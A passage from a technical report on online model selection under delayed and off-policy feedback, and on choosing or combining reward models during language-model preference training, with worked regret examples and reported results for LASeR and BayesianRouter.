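Ordinary fine-tuning instead makes the expert's answers as probable as possible, and Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail under the same assumption. Suppose the true reward function accepts only the answer 0, and a second accepts both 0 and 1. The expert then always answers 0, which both functions accept. A policy that answers 0 on the demonstrated prompts and 1 on all others makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, but it is wrong on every new prompt.

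The main obstacle is the assumption about the set of reward functions. Real reward models all make mistakes, so each of the four would eventually reject a correct expert answer, and the simple version would set every weight to zero. The softer version would keep running, but its guarantee covers only reward functions in the set. Computation is another limit, because the method stores a weight for every reward function. This is easy for four reward models but impossible for all possible settings of a large neural network, even though the number of demonstrations would grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

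The online guarantees hold for any sequence of prompts, so prompts may shift freely. But the simple version can't always adapt when what counts as a good answer changes, because a reward function with weight 0 stays at 0 even if it becomes the right one.

### Late and missing outcomes

Sometimes the true loss arrives d rounds after the choice. A simple remedy is to rotate through d + 1 copies of a bandit algorithm, so that each copy receives the loss from its last choice before it chooses again. With K = 4 candidates, T = 10,000 rounds and a delay of d = 100, each of the 101 copies gets about 99 rounds, and the total regret is about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Better algorithms achieve √((K+d)T), or about 1,020, compared with 200 without delay.

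These rates hold for arbitrary losses. If each candidate's losses are random draws from a fixed distribution, delay matters much less. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017), the delay adds an amount to the regret that depends on the delay's mean and variance but does not grow with T.

An early signal can shorten the wait for a loss. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) study a selector that immediately observes one of S states, such as "satisfied", "asked again" or "left", and observes the loss d rounds later. The loss depends on the candidate only through the state. Once the selector has at least d past losses for a state, it immediately uses a slightly lowered average of them in place of the new loss. Until then, it waits for the loss itself.

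If each state keeps the same average loss, the regret is of order √((K + min(S, d))T), up to logarithms. With three states in the example, that is about 265 instead of 1,020. If the states' losses can change arbitrarily, the early signal does not improve the rate. In simulations with eight candidates and a delay of 100, the benefit shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12.

The assumption that the state determines the loss is risky. If two models satisfy users equally but one gives harmful advice, this algorithm assigns both the same average loss for "satisfied", even after the harm appears in the delayed losses. Delay also limits how fast any selector can follow a change, because the observed losses don't reflect the change for d rounds. In 2023, Esposito and colleagues knew of no algorithm with a guarantee on switching regret under delay.

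Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, train a policy on logs in which the target reward, such as a purchase or a rating, is often missing, while secondary rewards such as clicks are always present. Training on clicks alone gives a biased policy if clicks are a poor guide to purchases, but using only the records with a target reward discards most of the data.

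Their method, HyPeR, combines the two much as audits correct a judge. It predicts the target reward from the context and the action, revises the prediction using the secondary rewards, and then corrects it wherever the target is known. Suppose the first prediction is 0.5, the clicks raise it to 0.7, and the true reward is 1 but only 20 percent of rewards are visible. The estimate is 0.7 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.2 if the reward is visible and 0.7 if it is not, which averages 1. Without the clicks, the two values would be 3.0 and 0.5, which have the same average but vary more. The secondary rewards therefore reduce noise whenever they improve the prediction, and they add no bias.

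This holds only if the chance of seeing a reward does not depend on the reward. Ratings often violate this condition. If half the users are satisfied, and 30 percent of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 10 percent of the others do, then 75 percent of the ratings are favourable. HyPeR would divide every correction by the overall rate of 20 percent and keep much of this bias.

In simulations, Takehi and colleagues found that HyPeR outperformed methods that used only one type of reward in most settings. When target rewards were very rare, training partly for the secondary rewards helped, because it reduced noise more than it increased bias. HyPeR also did best on KuaiRec, the video dataset, with 1,000 training records and 20 percent of target rewards visible. That test was probably too easy, because the secondary rewards partly revealed the missing target rewards. The target was the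 ratio of a user's watch time to the video's length, and two of the four secondary rewards recorded whether this ratio was at least 2 and whether it was below 0.5.

### Outcomes of another policy

A company may want to try a new router while the old one still serves its users. Both routers choose a candidate for each prompt, but only the old router's choice produces a result. This is called off-policy feedback. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu, 2022) assumes that the old router, called the behaviour policy, picks each candidate with a fixed probability, and that a candidate's reward is the same whichever router chose it.

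Their selector uses exponential weights with implicit exploration, but it divides each observed reward by the behaviour policy's probability plus γ instead of its own probability plus γ. Because the selector uses rewards, adding γ makes rarely tried candidates look worse, whereas with losses it would make them look better. Making them look worse is useful because the new router's picks produce no data, so the router gains nothing from exploring.

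If the behaviour policy picks a candidate with probability b, the selector sees that candidate's reward about bT times in T rounds. The error in its estimated total reward is then about √(T/b). The regret bound reflects this through the coverage ratio

$$C=\sum_a \frac{\pi^*(a)}{b(a)},$$

where π* is the policy with which one compares the selector. For a single candidate, C is 1/b. If the designer tunes the learning rate for a particular C, the regret is at most √(2CT ln K). A learning rate that does not depend on C gives (1 + C/2)√(T ln K) against all candidates at once. The table shows both bounds for four candidates and 10,000 rounds.

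| Old router's use of the candidate | Coverage ratio | Bound, tuned for this ratio | Bound, one setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.18 | 181 | 187 |
| 25% | 4 | 333 | 353 |
| 5% | 20 | 745 | 1,295 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,665 | 6,005 |

At 25 percent for each candidate, the tuned bound equals the bound for EXP3 with ordinary bandit feedback. There is no bound for a candidate that the old router never uses.

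If the probabilities are unknown, the selector can estimate them from the old router's choices, which gives regret of order C√(T ln(KT)). In a simulation with 100 candidates, plain EXP3 did badly even when the behaviour policy often picked the best overall candidate. The version with implicit exploration did much better in that case.

Coverage is far harder to achieve when each action is a whole reply, because a model assigns almost no probability to any particular long text. Old logs can therefore help a new router choose among existing models, but they contain little direct evidence about the texts a new model would write.

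The guarantee compares the selector with one fixed policy, so it does not cover a change in which candidate is best. Such a change is especially hard to detect here because the old router may have stopped using the now-improved candidate long ago. If the router makes 5 percent of its picks uniformly at random, each of the four candidates gets at least 1.25 percent of the picks, and no coverage ratio exceeds 80.

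## What if the candidates learn, or the environment reacts to the choice?

In the bounds so far, regret compares the selector's losses with those each candidate would have had in the same rounds. This comparison can mislead if a candidate improves only when the selector uses it, or if the selector's choice changes later inputs.

### Candidates that improve with use

*Online Model Selection* (Cella, Gentile and Pontil, 2020) studies candidates whose expected loss falls with each use. Suppose model A always has an expected loss of 0.3. Model B trains on every prompt it answers, and its expected loss on its n-th use is 0.1 + 0.8/√n. B's expected loss starts at 0.9, matches A's on the 16th use and falls to 0.18 by the 100th. Over 10,000 rounds, the total expected loss is 3,000 if we always use A and about 1,160 if we always use B.

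A selector that tries B five times sees an average loss of 0.62, twice A's. If it then switches permanently to A, B stops improving and the selector's total loss is about 3,000. Its static regret is below 2, because after five uses B would have lost 0.43 in any later round, more than A. Static regret therefore doesn't reflect the mistake of abandoning B, which added more than 1,800 to the loss.

Training all K candidates equally avoids this mistake, but the eventual winner then gets only 1/K of the data. Cella and colleagues instead fit a learning curve to each candidate and drop those whose predicted final loss is clearly too high. Their method requires knowing the shape of the curve in advance, which here is 1/√n.

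### Corral

Agarwal and colleagues use a more ambitious benchmark, the loss a learning candidate would have had running alone from the start. They prove that no selector can meet this benchmark for every learner. In their counterexample, each of two learners chooses between two actions and bases all its later choices on the result of round 1. If the selector uses the wrong learner in that round, the other learner never gets the result it needs and picks at random from then on. It loses 0.15 per round instead of 0.1, or 500 more over 10,000 rounds.

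Their algorithm, Corral, therefore requires its candidates to be stable. Let R(T) be a candidate's regret when it runs alone. Under a selector, the candidate sees only importance-weighted losses, which can be as large as 1/p if its probability of being chosen is p. The candidate is stable if its regret on these rescaled losses is at most

$$\mathbb E[\rho^{\alpha}]\,R(T),\qquad \rho=\max_t \frac{1}{p_t},\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

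If p never falls below 0.01, ρ is at most 100, so the candidate's regret may grow tenfold for α = 1/2 and a hundredfold for α = 1. Many bandit algorithms meet the condition, some after a small modification. EXP4 and Thompson sampling have α = 1/2. A language model in training usually has no proven regret bound, so a designer cannot check whether it meets the condition.

Each round of Corral has four steps.

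1. Every candidate proposes an action. Corral picks one candidate at random and observes the loss of its action.
2. It sends each candidate its importance-weighted loss.
3. It updates the probabilities through their inverses, where ℓ̂ is the same importance-weighted loss and λ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}(i)}=\frac{1}{p_t(i)}+\eta_i\big(\hat\ell_t(i)-\lambda\big).$$

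4. If a candidate's probability has fallen below a threshold, Corral raises that candidate's learning rate ηᵢ by a factor of e^{1/ln T}, or 11 percent for 10,000 rounds. The new threshold is half the current probability.

The update in step 3 comes from a log-barrier regulariser, a penalty of −ln p(i)/ηᵢ per candidate that grows without limit as the candidate's probability approaches zero. Weak candidates therefore lose probability far more slowly than they do under exponential weights. With two candidates and a learning rate of 0.1, a candidate that trails by 100 units of estimated loss has a probability of 9 percent under the log barrier, compared with 0.005 percent under EXP3.

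The rising learning rate lets a neglected candidate recover quickly once it improves. It also makes the proof work. For M candidates, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret against a given candidate is at most

$$\frac{M}{\eta}+\eta T-\frac{\rho}{\eta}+\rho^{\alpha}R(T).$$

The last term is the harm done by neglect. The negative term comes from increasing the learning rate and also grows with ρ. If η is small enough, the negative term cancels the harm even for α = 1, and the regret is of order √(MT) + M·R(T). For four candidates, 10,000 rounds and R = 200, this expression equals 1,000.

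The designer has to know R(T) to set η, and the constants in the bound are large. In the example, the theorem's η is 0.000014. The bound's first term, including its logarithm, is then about 2.7 million, but no selector can lose more than 10,000. A practical version needs a much higher η than the one in the proof.

### Regret balancing

*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler rule. Each candidate comes with a stated bound Rᵢ(n) on its regret after n uses, measured against the best achievable average. The bound may be false. The selector always uses the candidate whose bound is currently smallest, which keeps the bounds nearly equal.

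Suppose the promised regret bounds are √n for model A and 2√n for model B, the learner from before. The best achievable loss is 0.1. Measured against that, B's regret never exceeds 1.6√n, so its bound is true. A's bound is false because A loses 0.2 more than the best achievable loss on every use. After 500 rounds, A has been used 400 times and B 100 times.

| Round | A's bound | B's bound | Model used |
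|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | √400 = 20.000 | 2√100 = 20.000 | A (tie) |
| 502 | √401 = 20.025 | 2√100 = 20.000 | B |
| 503 | √401 = 20.025 | 2√101 = 20.100 | A |

After two more uses of A, the bounds are equal again. A thus gets four uses for each use of B, whatever their losses.

The losses matter only in a second step, which drops candidates that break their bounds. If ℓ̄ᵢ is a candidate's average loss and wᵢ a margin for chance, the selector drops candidate i when

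$$\bar\ell_i-\frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i}-w_i\;>\;\min_j\big(\bar\ell_j+w_j\big).$$

The left side is the lowest the best achievable loss could be if i's bound were true. The right side is a loss that some candidate has already achieved. In round 505, with 95 percent margins, the left side for A is 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the right side is at least 0.40, so A stays. At about round 3,400 both sides reach 0.24, and the selector drops A soon afterwards. The selector's total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 1,680, compared with 1,160 for B alone and 3,000 for A alone. B survives its poor start because its bound permits an excess loss of 0.89 per use after five uses.

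For bounds of the form dᵢ√n, the regret is of order (M + d√F)·d√T, where F is the number of false bounds and d is the coefficient for the best candidate whose bound is true. In the example, this expression equals 800, and the actual regret is about 680. Unlike Corral, balancing doesn't require the designer to know which bound to aim for. However, it assumes that the best achievable average stays fixed, so it offers no guarantee if a provider changes a model.

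Promised bounds taken from theory are usually far too loose, so Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, estimate the coefficients dᵢ during the run. One version, D³RB, starts every coefficient at the same low value and doubles it when the candidate fails the test, instead of dropping the candidate. If A's coefficient doubled from 1 to 2 at round 3,400, the selector would stop using A until B had caught up with A's 2,720 uses. The other, ED²RB, computes the coefficient directly from the gap between the candidate's average reward and the highest average.

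One of these two versions had the lowest regret on five of six simulated tasks, none of which included a shift. In one of those five, all the candidates were identical copies of one unreliable learner. D³RB had a regret of 431, compared with 5,498 for Corral and 5,892 for EXP3, because it could settle on a copy that had a lucky start. Plain UCB had the lowest regret on the remaining task, with 918 against 1,413 for ED²RB. But UCB is risky because it may abandon a good learner after an unlucky run. Arora, Marinov and Mohri (2021) proved in *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* that its regret can therefore be proportional to T if it runs one copy of each learner. Their remedy is to run about 2 ln T copies of each, or 19 for 10,000 rounds, and judge each learner by its median copy.

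Sharing data can remove the problem of neglect. In the experiments in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), learners that shared data learned faster. In the training run, an audited pair can train all four reward models, whichever one the selector used. A router can share data this way only if model B can learn from a graded reply that model A wrote.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose a measure for environments that react. Write ℓₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) for a loss that may depend on every choice so far. Policy regret is

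$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)\Big]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i).$$

The second sum is the loss the system would have had if it had used candidate i from the start, with the environment reacting to that candidate. Static regret keeps the actual history and changes only the current choice. In the example with the learner, the selector that stops choosing B has a static regret below 2 and a policy regret of about 1,840.

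Low policy regret can require high static regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment where repeating the same choice loses 0.5 per round. Switching after two identical choices loses 0 in that round, but the next round loses 1 whatever the selector does. A selector that always uses A has no policy regret, but its static regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, because switching to B in any one round would have lost 0 in that round.

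No selector can keep policy regret low in every environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with the environment from the beginning of this report, where the first choice determines all later losses. With four candidates, any selector starts with at least one of them with probability 1/4 or more. If starting with that candidate ruins all later rounds, the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,500. This regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the first choice affects every later round.

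If losses depend only on the current choice and the last m choices, learning is possible again. The selector keeps each candidate for a batch of τ rounds and gives EXP3 the batch's average loss as a single observation. Earlier choices can distort only the first m rounds of a batch, which adds at most mT/τ to the regret. Because EXP3 gets fewer observations, its own regret bound rises to √(2KTτ ln K). For four candidates, a million rounds and a known memory of m = 10, the best batch length is about 330 rounds, and the bound on total regret is about 91,000, or 0.09 per round. With the best batch length, the bound grows as T^{2/3}. Replacing EXP3 with EXP3.S gives a rate of S^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to logarithms, against sequences with S switches, so the selector can also follow a changing environment.

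### Switching costs

The simplest reacting environment adds 1 to the loss for each switch. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that, with K candidates and T rounds, worst-case regret under bandit feedback must then grow at least as fast as K^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, all candidates' losses rise and fall together in a kind of random walk, and one candidate is always slightly better. A selector that stays with one candidate observes only the shared movement, so it has to switch to compare candidates.

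With two candidates, a million rounds and a gap of 0.01 in loss per round, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find the better candidate. Each switch adds 1 to the loss, so finding the better candidate adds about 10,000, about as much as never finding it. EXP3 does worse, because on some loss sequences it switches in nearly a constant share of all rounds.

Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, show that the common movement is essential. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a selector can keep regret close to √T with only about log log T switches. A router's losses probably fall between these two cases, because a batch of hard prompts raises every model's loss at once.

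They also show that full information helps less as the environment's memory grows. The table gives the rates for policy regret, leaving out logarithms.

| What the loss depends on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current choice only | √T | √T |
| The current choice, plus 1 for a switch | √T | T^{2/3} |
| The current choice and a fixed number (two or more) of past ones | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} |
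| All past choices | T | T |

### What survives in a training run

In the training run, each choice of reward model affects every later pair. The batch method assumes that such effects fade. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) states the condition exactly: after m rounds with the same choice, the environment responds as if that choice had always been in force. Training doesn't meet this condition, because a policy that has had 1,000 updates from R1 and then 100 from R2 differs from one trained on R2 alone. The T^{2/3} guarantee therefore does not apply, and the training run belongs in the last row of the table unless the developer limits the run's memory, for example by returning to a saved checkpoint and discarding the training since then.

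The static guarantees of Hedge and EXP3 still hold, because they allow losses to depend on past choices. Corral's also holds if the candidates are stable. But these guarantees compare the selector with each fixed candidate only on the pairs that the policy actually wrote. Suppose training on early labels from R1 leads the policy to pad its replies, and all four reward models misjudge 30 percent of padded pairs. If R2 had labelled from the start, the replies would have stayed short and R2 would have misjudged 10 percent. Over 10,000 rounds the selector makes about 3,000 errors. Its static regret is zero because every model would have made as many errors on the same pairs, but its policy regret is 2,000 because using R2 from the start would have led to only about 1,000.

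Regret balancing assumes inputs that do not depend on the selector, so its guarantee does not hold here. Marinov and Zimmert show that optimal switching regret also cannot be achieved under bandit feedback when the number of changes is unknown.

The outcome may be better than the worst case. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved that low static regret implies low policy regret when the other side also runs a stable learning algorithm such as Hedge, whose behavior changes little in response to a few recent choices. A policy trained in small steps may be similarly stable. But the proof's comparison changes only the last m choices, so the result does not cover a bias that builds up over thousands of labels.

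A developer can look for such a bias directly by copying the policy at a checkpoint, training one copy with each reward model for a few hundred updates, and auditing the replies from all four copies. This takes four times the computation for that stretch, and it misses any effect that takes longer to appear.

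## How well does choosing reward models during training work?

Although the theory guarantees little for a training run, two research groups have built selectors for this setting, and both report better policies than they got from any single reward model. During the run, both selectors learn from the policy's training loss instead of human labels, and that loss can be low even when the reward model is wrong.

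### Refitting a reward model as the policy changes

A selector can only choose among the reward models it has, and all of them may become less accurate as the policy moves away from the replies in their training data. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model on the old human comparisons, with new weights. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the replies and π is the current one, a comparison between y_w and y_l gets the weight

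$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

This is importance weighting again. If the current policy is six times as likely as the old one to write a pair, that pair counts six times, so the weighted old data approximate a sample from the current policy. With N comparisons and no weight above W, the refitted model's expected error on current pairs exceeds the best achievable error by an amount of order W/√N.

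The difficulty is that W can be extremely large or small. If the current policy gives each token 10 percent more probability than the policy that generated the data, the weight for two replies of 50 tokens is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely to write then still gets a weight of about 0.9, so the data are almost unweighted. They refit the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples, and each time they move the reference for the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one.

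In most of the tests, a larger reward model judged the outputs instead of humans. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the full method beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent under standard RLHF. On chatbot prompts, the gain was about 3 points. The weights probably explain little of these gains. In a single-run comparison on the summaries, standard RLHF scored 59.6 percent, moving the KL reference alone scored 67.5 percent, and the full method scored 71.7 percent. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights far more unequal, did not improve the result.

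The method also requires the original comparisons and the probability of each compared response under the policy that generated it. A developer who downloads four reward models from a leaderboard will rarely have either.

Labels can also become outdated because people's preferences change. To account for this, Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's DPO loss by γ^{T−t−1}, where t is the step when the comparison was made and T is the current step. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 20 steps older than the newest one gets 36 percent as much weight as the newest one. This method beat standard DPO under simulated drift and did about as well without drift. Discounting by age doesn't address the shift that the policy itself causes, because even a recent label is of little use if the policy no longer produces the labeled reply.

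### LASeR

LASeR, the selector of Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the reward models fixed and chooses one per batch of 16 prompts.

1. The policy converts each prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the selector averages these lists over the batch.
2. LinUCB uses the average to pick one of the four reward models.
3. The policy writes 30 replies to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and ten pairs per prompt become training data.
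4. The policy trains on the pairs, and the selector treats the negative training loss as its reward. It rescales this number so that the 20th percentile of past values becomes 0 and the 80th becomes 1.

The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B. The reward models were four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Qwen1.5, Eurus and OLMo), which scored a reply by the log-probability they assigned to it. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks: StrategyQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

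| How the training pairs got their labels | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training, only human-written answers | 71.8 |
| Average of the four reward models' scores | 73.7 |
| Weighted average, with weights learned by multiplicative updates | 74.1 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.7 |
| Zephyr, the best of the four on the RewardBench leaderboard | 74.9 |
| Qwen1.5, the best of the four in hindsight | 75.1 |
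| Only the pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.4 |
| LASeR with LinUCB | 76.3 |
| LASeR with EXP3 | 76.4 |

LASeR beat the best single reward model by 1.2 points, which is probably not a fluke of one run, because the standard deviation on each task was below 0.3 points over five runs. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, GPT-4o chose LASeR's policy over the one trained with Zephyr 56 percent of the time, and over the one trained on averaged scores 73 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also tried LASeR without training the policy, using the selected reward model to pick the best of several sampled replies to questions about long documents. LASeR scored 37.5 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer for questions about a single document, compared with 35.1 for Zephyr. On summaries, the two were level. LASeR took half as long to train as score averaging,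 which runs all four reward models on every reply.

Adapting to changes during training seems to explain little of the gain. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the selector on WildChat, then froze it and used it for the three question sets, average accuracy was 76.2 percent, almost the same as with continued learning. The prompts' content also mattered little on these tasks, since EXP3 ignores it and did equally well. Content mattered more on WildChat, where the selector used Qwen1.5 for about half of the mathematical prompts and preferred OLMo and Eurus for creative writing. These choices match the models' strengths on RewardBench, which the selector had no access to.

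### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, found that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Their selector, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of replies instead of for each batch, and starts with knowledge from human-labelled data.

The first part is an offline router. Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded which ones picked the better reply. A small language model (135 million parameters) learned to turn a prompt and two replies into a list of numbers h, and each reward model n got a list of coefficients eₙ. For each pair, training raised the score h·eₙ of any reward model that picked correctly above the scores of those that picked wrongly. In a second training task, the router predicted separately whether each reward model would be right, so pairs on which all four agreed also contributed.

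The second part is linear Thompson sampling, which learns during the run. As in LASeR, the reward comes from the training loss. Wu and Lu subtract each pair's loss from the batch average, so that reward models are not penalized for labelling a hard batch, and then rescale the result as LASeR does.

The offline coefficients eₙ connect the offline router to the online selector by serving as the starting means of the normal distributions from which Thompson sampling draws. A small starting variance (0.02, compared with 1 when there is no offline router) keeps the selector close to these coefficients until it has a lot of data. This assumes that the offline and online scores are comparable, but the offline score reflects which reward model is more likely to be right, while the online score predicts a rescaled training loss.

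Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using four small reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The first three columns show how a GPT-4 judge scored the trained policy against the starting policy, which therefore scores 50. The other two show accuracy.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
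| BayesianRouter, offline part only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Best single reward model for each column | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Vote weighted by agreement | 61.74 | 56.25 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
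| Random choice | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |

LASeR beat random choice on four of the five benchmarks here, but it never matched the best single reward model. The contrast with the original LASeR results may be partly due to the pools of reward models, since a selector gains more when its candidates have different strengths. The makeup of the batches may also contribute. In the WildChat tests, Nguyen and colleagues gave each batch prompts of one category, so LinUCB could use the batch average to distinguish between categories. The average over 16 mixed prompts varies little from batch to batch. Methods also often do best when their developers test them, and that caution applies to both papers.

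BayesianRouter came first on every benchmark, but its leads over the best single reward model are small. AlpacaEval-2 has 805 prompts, so a score near 63 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point lead. The lead on MT-Bench is two prompts out of 80. The first three of the five columns test the same policy, so the results come from only three training runs. Wu and Lu do not report how much the results vary between runs.

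### When a low training loss is misleading

Suppose training has made the policy favour padded replies. For one pair, it has raised the log-probability of the padded reply by 2 relative to the concise one, compared with the reference policy. R1 scores the padded reply higher, and R2 the concise one. With β = 1, the DPO loss is −log σ(2) = 0.13 on R1's label and −log σ(−2) = 2.13 on R2's. The selector therefore rates R1 above R2 whichever reply is actually better. In partial monitoring terms, the signal does not depend on the outcome, so the game is hopeless unless an assumption links the training loss to which reply is better.

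The error can also reinforce itself. As R1 labels more often, the policy favours padding more, which lowers R1's training loss and leads the selector to pick R1 more often. For question answering, LASeR adds a second term to the loss, the average negative log-probability of the winning reply. This term directly favours reward models that choose replies to which the policy already assigns high probability. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the selector may also wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

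Wu and Lu acknowledge the objection and give two answers. First, a flawed reward model that agrees with the policy can have a low loss only on a narrow range of replies. Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models, whose labels move the policy out of that range, so the flawed model's loss rises. Second, good reward models are consistent, so the policy learns their preferences more easily and reaches a lower loss.

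The first answer works only if the other reward models label often enough to move the policy, and they label less and less as R1's marks improve. It also fails if they share R1's bias. The second answer relies on consistency, which is not the same as accuracy. A reward model that always preferred the shorter reply would be perfectly consistent, and a policy could learn its rule very quickly.

Wu and Lu checked the labels directly by running a replay on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, whose correct labels are known. The selector chose a reward model for each pair, and the policy trained on the resulting label.

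| Labelling method | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48 |
| LASeR | 85.54 |
| Majority vote | 85.64 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 85.68 |
| Best single reward model | 87.65 |
| Online part only, comparing the losses of all four reward models | 87.72 |
| BayesianRouter, offline part only | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter | 88.23 |

Online updating raised the offline router's accuracy by 0.31 points, or about nine pairs. Without the offline router, learning from the training loss did slightly better than random choice and clearly worse than always using the best reward model. Most of BayesianRouter's advantage in labelling therefore comes from the 50,402 labelled pairs it started with.

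The replay gives some support to the training loss as a signal. In the sixth row, the selector got a reward of 1 if the chosen reward model's loss was no higher than the average of all four on the same pair, and 0 otherwise. This removes the effect of hard pairs, and accuracy rose by 2 points. On these data, a reward model's agreement with the policy was some evidence that the reward model was right. That is plausible early in training, since Nguyen and colleagues found that an untrained Llama-3-8B already gave the better reply a slightly higher probability in most RewardBench pairs.

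But the replay cannot test the self-reinforcing error, because its replies come from a fixed dataset and stay the same however much the policy learns to favour padding. Wu and Lu also removed every pair that all four reward models got wrong, so the replay includes no errors shared by all four.

Nguyen and colleagues also added random noise to the reward models' scores. LASeR's accuracy fell by 0.55 points at a noise level of 0.3, compared with 1.6 points for using the reward models in rotation. Random noise makes labels inconsistent, which can show up in the training loss, so a steady bias toward padding would be a harder test.

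The other experiment replaced the training loss with a reward based on true correctness, calculated as the correctness of the winning answer minus that of the losing one. Average accuracy fell to 73.9 percent, below random choice. This is weaker evidence for the training loss than it seems, because the replacement reward is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. The reward model with the most accurate labels also may not be the one that improves the policy most.

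### Averaging, voting and weighting by disagreement

A developer who can run every reward model on every reply can combine their scores instead of choosing one model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three combined scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case) and an uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

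Suppose all four reward models give a concise reply a score of 3. Three of them give a padded reply a 2, but the fourth, which is faulty, gives it a 9. The table also shows the reverse case, where three models share the fault.

| Rule | Concise reply | Padded reply, one faulty model (2, 2, 2, 9) | Padded reply, three faulty models (9, 9, 9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.75 | 7.25 |
| Votes for the padded reply | – | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
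| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 3 | 2.83 | 6.33 |
| Worst case | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging lets a single faulty model decide the outcome. Voting and the variance penalty prevent this, but they fail when most of the models share the fault. The worst-case rule works as long as one model correctly gives a bad reply a low score, but a single model can block a good reply by scoring it unreasonably low. All the rules except voting need scores on a common scale, which reward models from different developers do not have.

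*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to DPO, which has no separate reward model. The method trains several policies on different parts of the data, calculates each policy's implied reward from its log-probabilities, and uses the lowest.

In the experiments, combining reward models did not clearly improve on using a good one. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, averaging the models' scores did worse than picking one model at random for each batch, perhaps because the models score on different scales. The strongest alternative to LASeR was keeping only the pairs on which the models agreed most. Wu and Lu weighted each pair by the share of reward models that backed the majority, so a 3–1 vote counted 0.75. This did better than a plain vote on four of five benchmarks, but it never beat the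 best single reward model.

### Changing reward weights during training

Some training runs use several rewards that measure different things, such as whether a reply has the right format and whether it is correct. All of them matter, so the problem is how much weight to give each at a given moment.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean within the current batch. If the correctness reward averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the format reward averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficients are about 0.02 and 0.5, so format gets 96 percent of the weight. The reasoning is that once nearly all replies earn the same reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

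The scheme in Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, called AdaReward, uses targets instead. JudgePanel trains a judge model with four rewards, for the final verdict, the quality of its discussion, its efficiency and its format. If δ is a reward's target minus its current average, AdaReward computes

$$\tilde w = \begin{cases} w\,(1+0.5\,\delta) & \text{if the reward is below its target,}\\ w\,(1+0.1\,\delta) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

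keeps w̃ within fixed limits, and replaces w with 0.3w + 0.7w̃ every five steps. The verdict reward starts with a weight of 5 and has a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.60, δ is 0.35 and the weight rises to 5.61. Weights fall much more slowly. The format reward has a target of 0.99, so even a perfect average lowers its weight by less than 0.1 percent per update.

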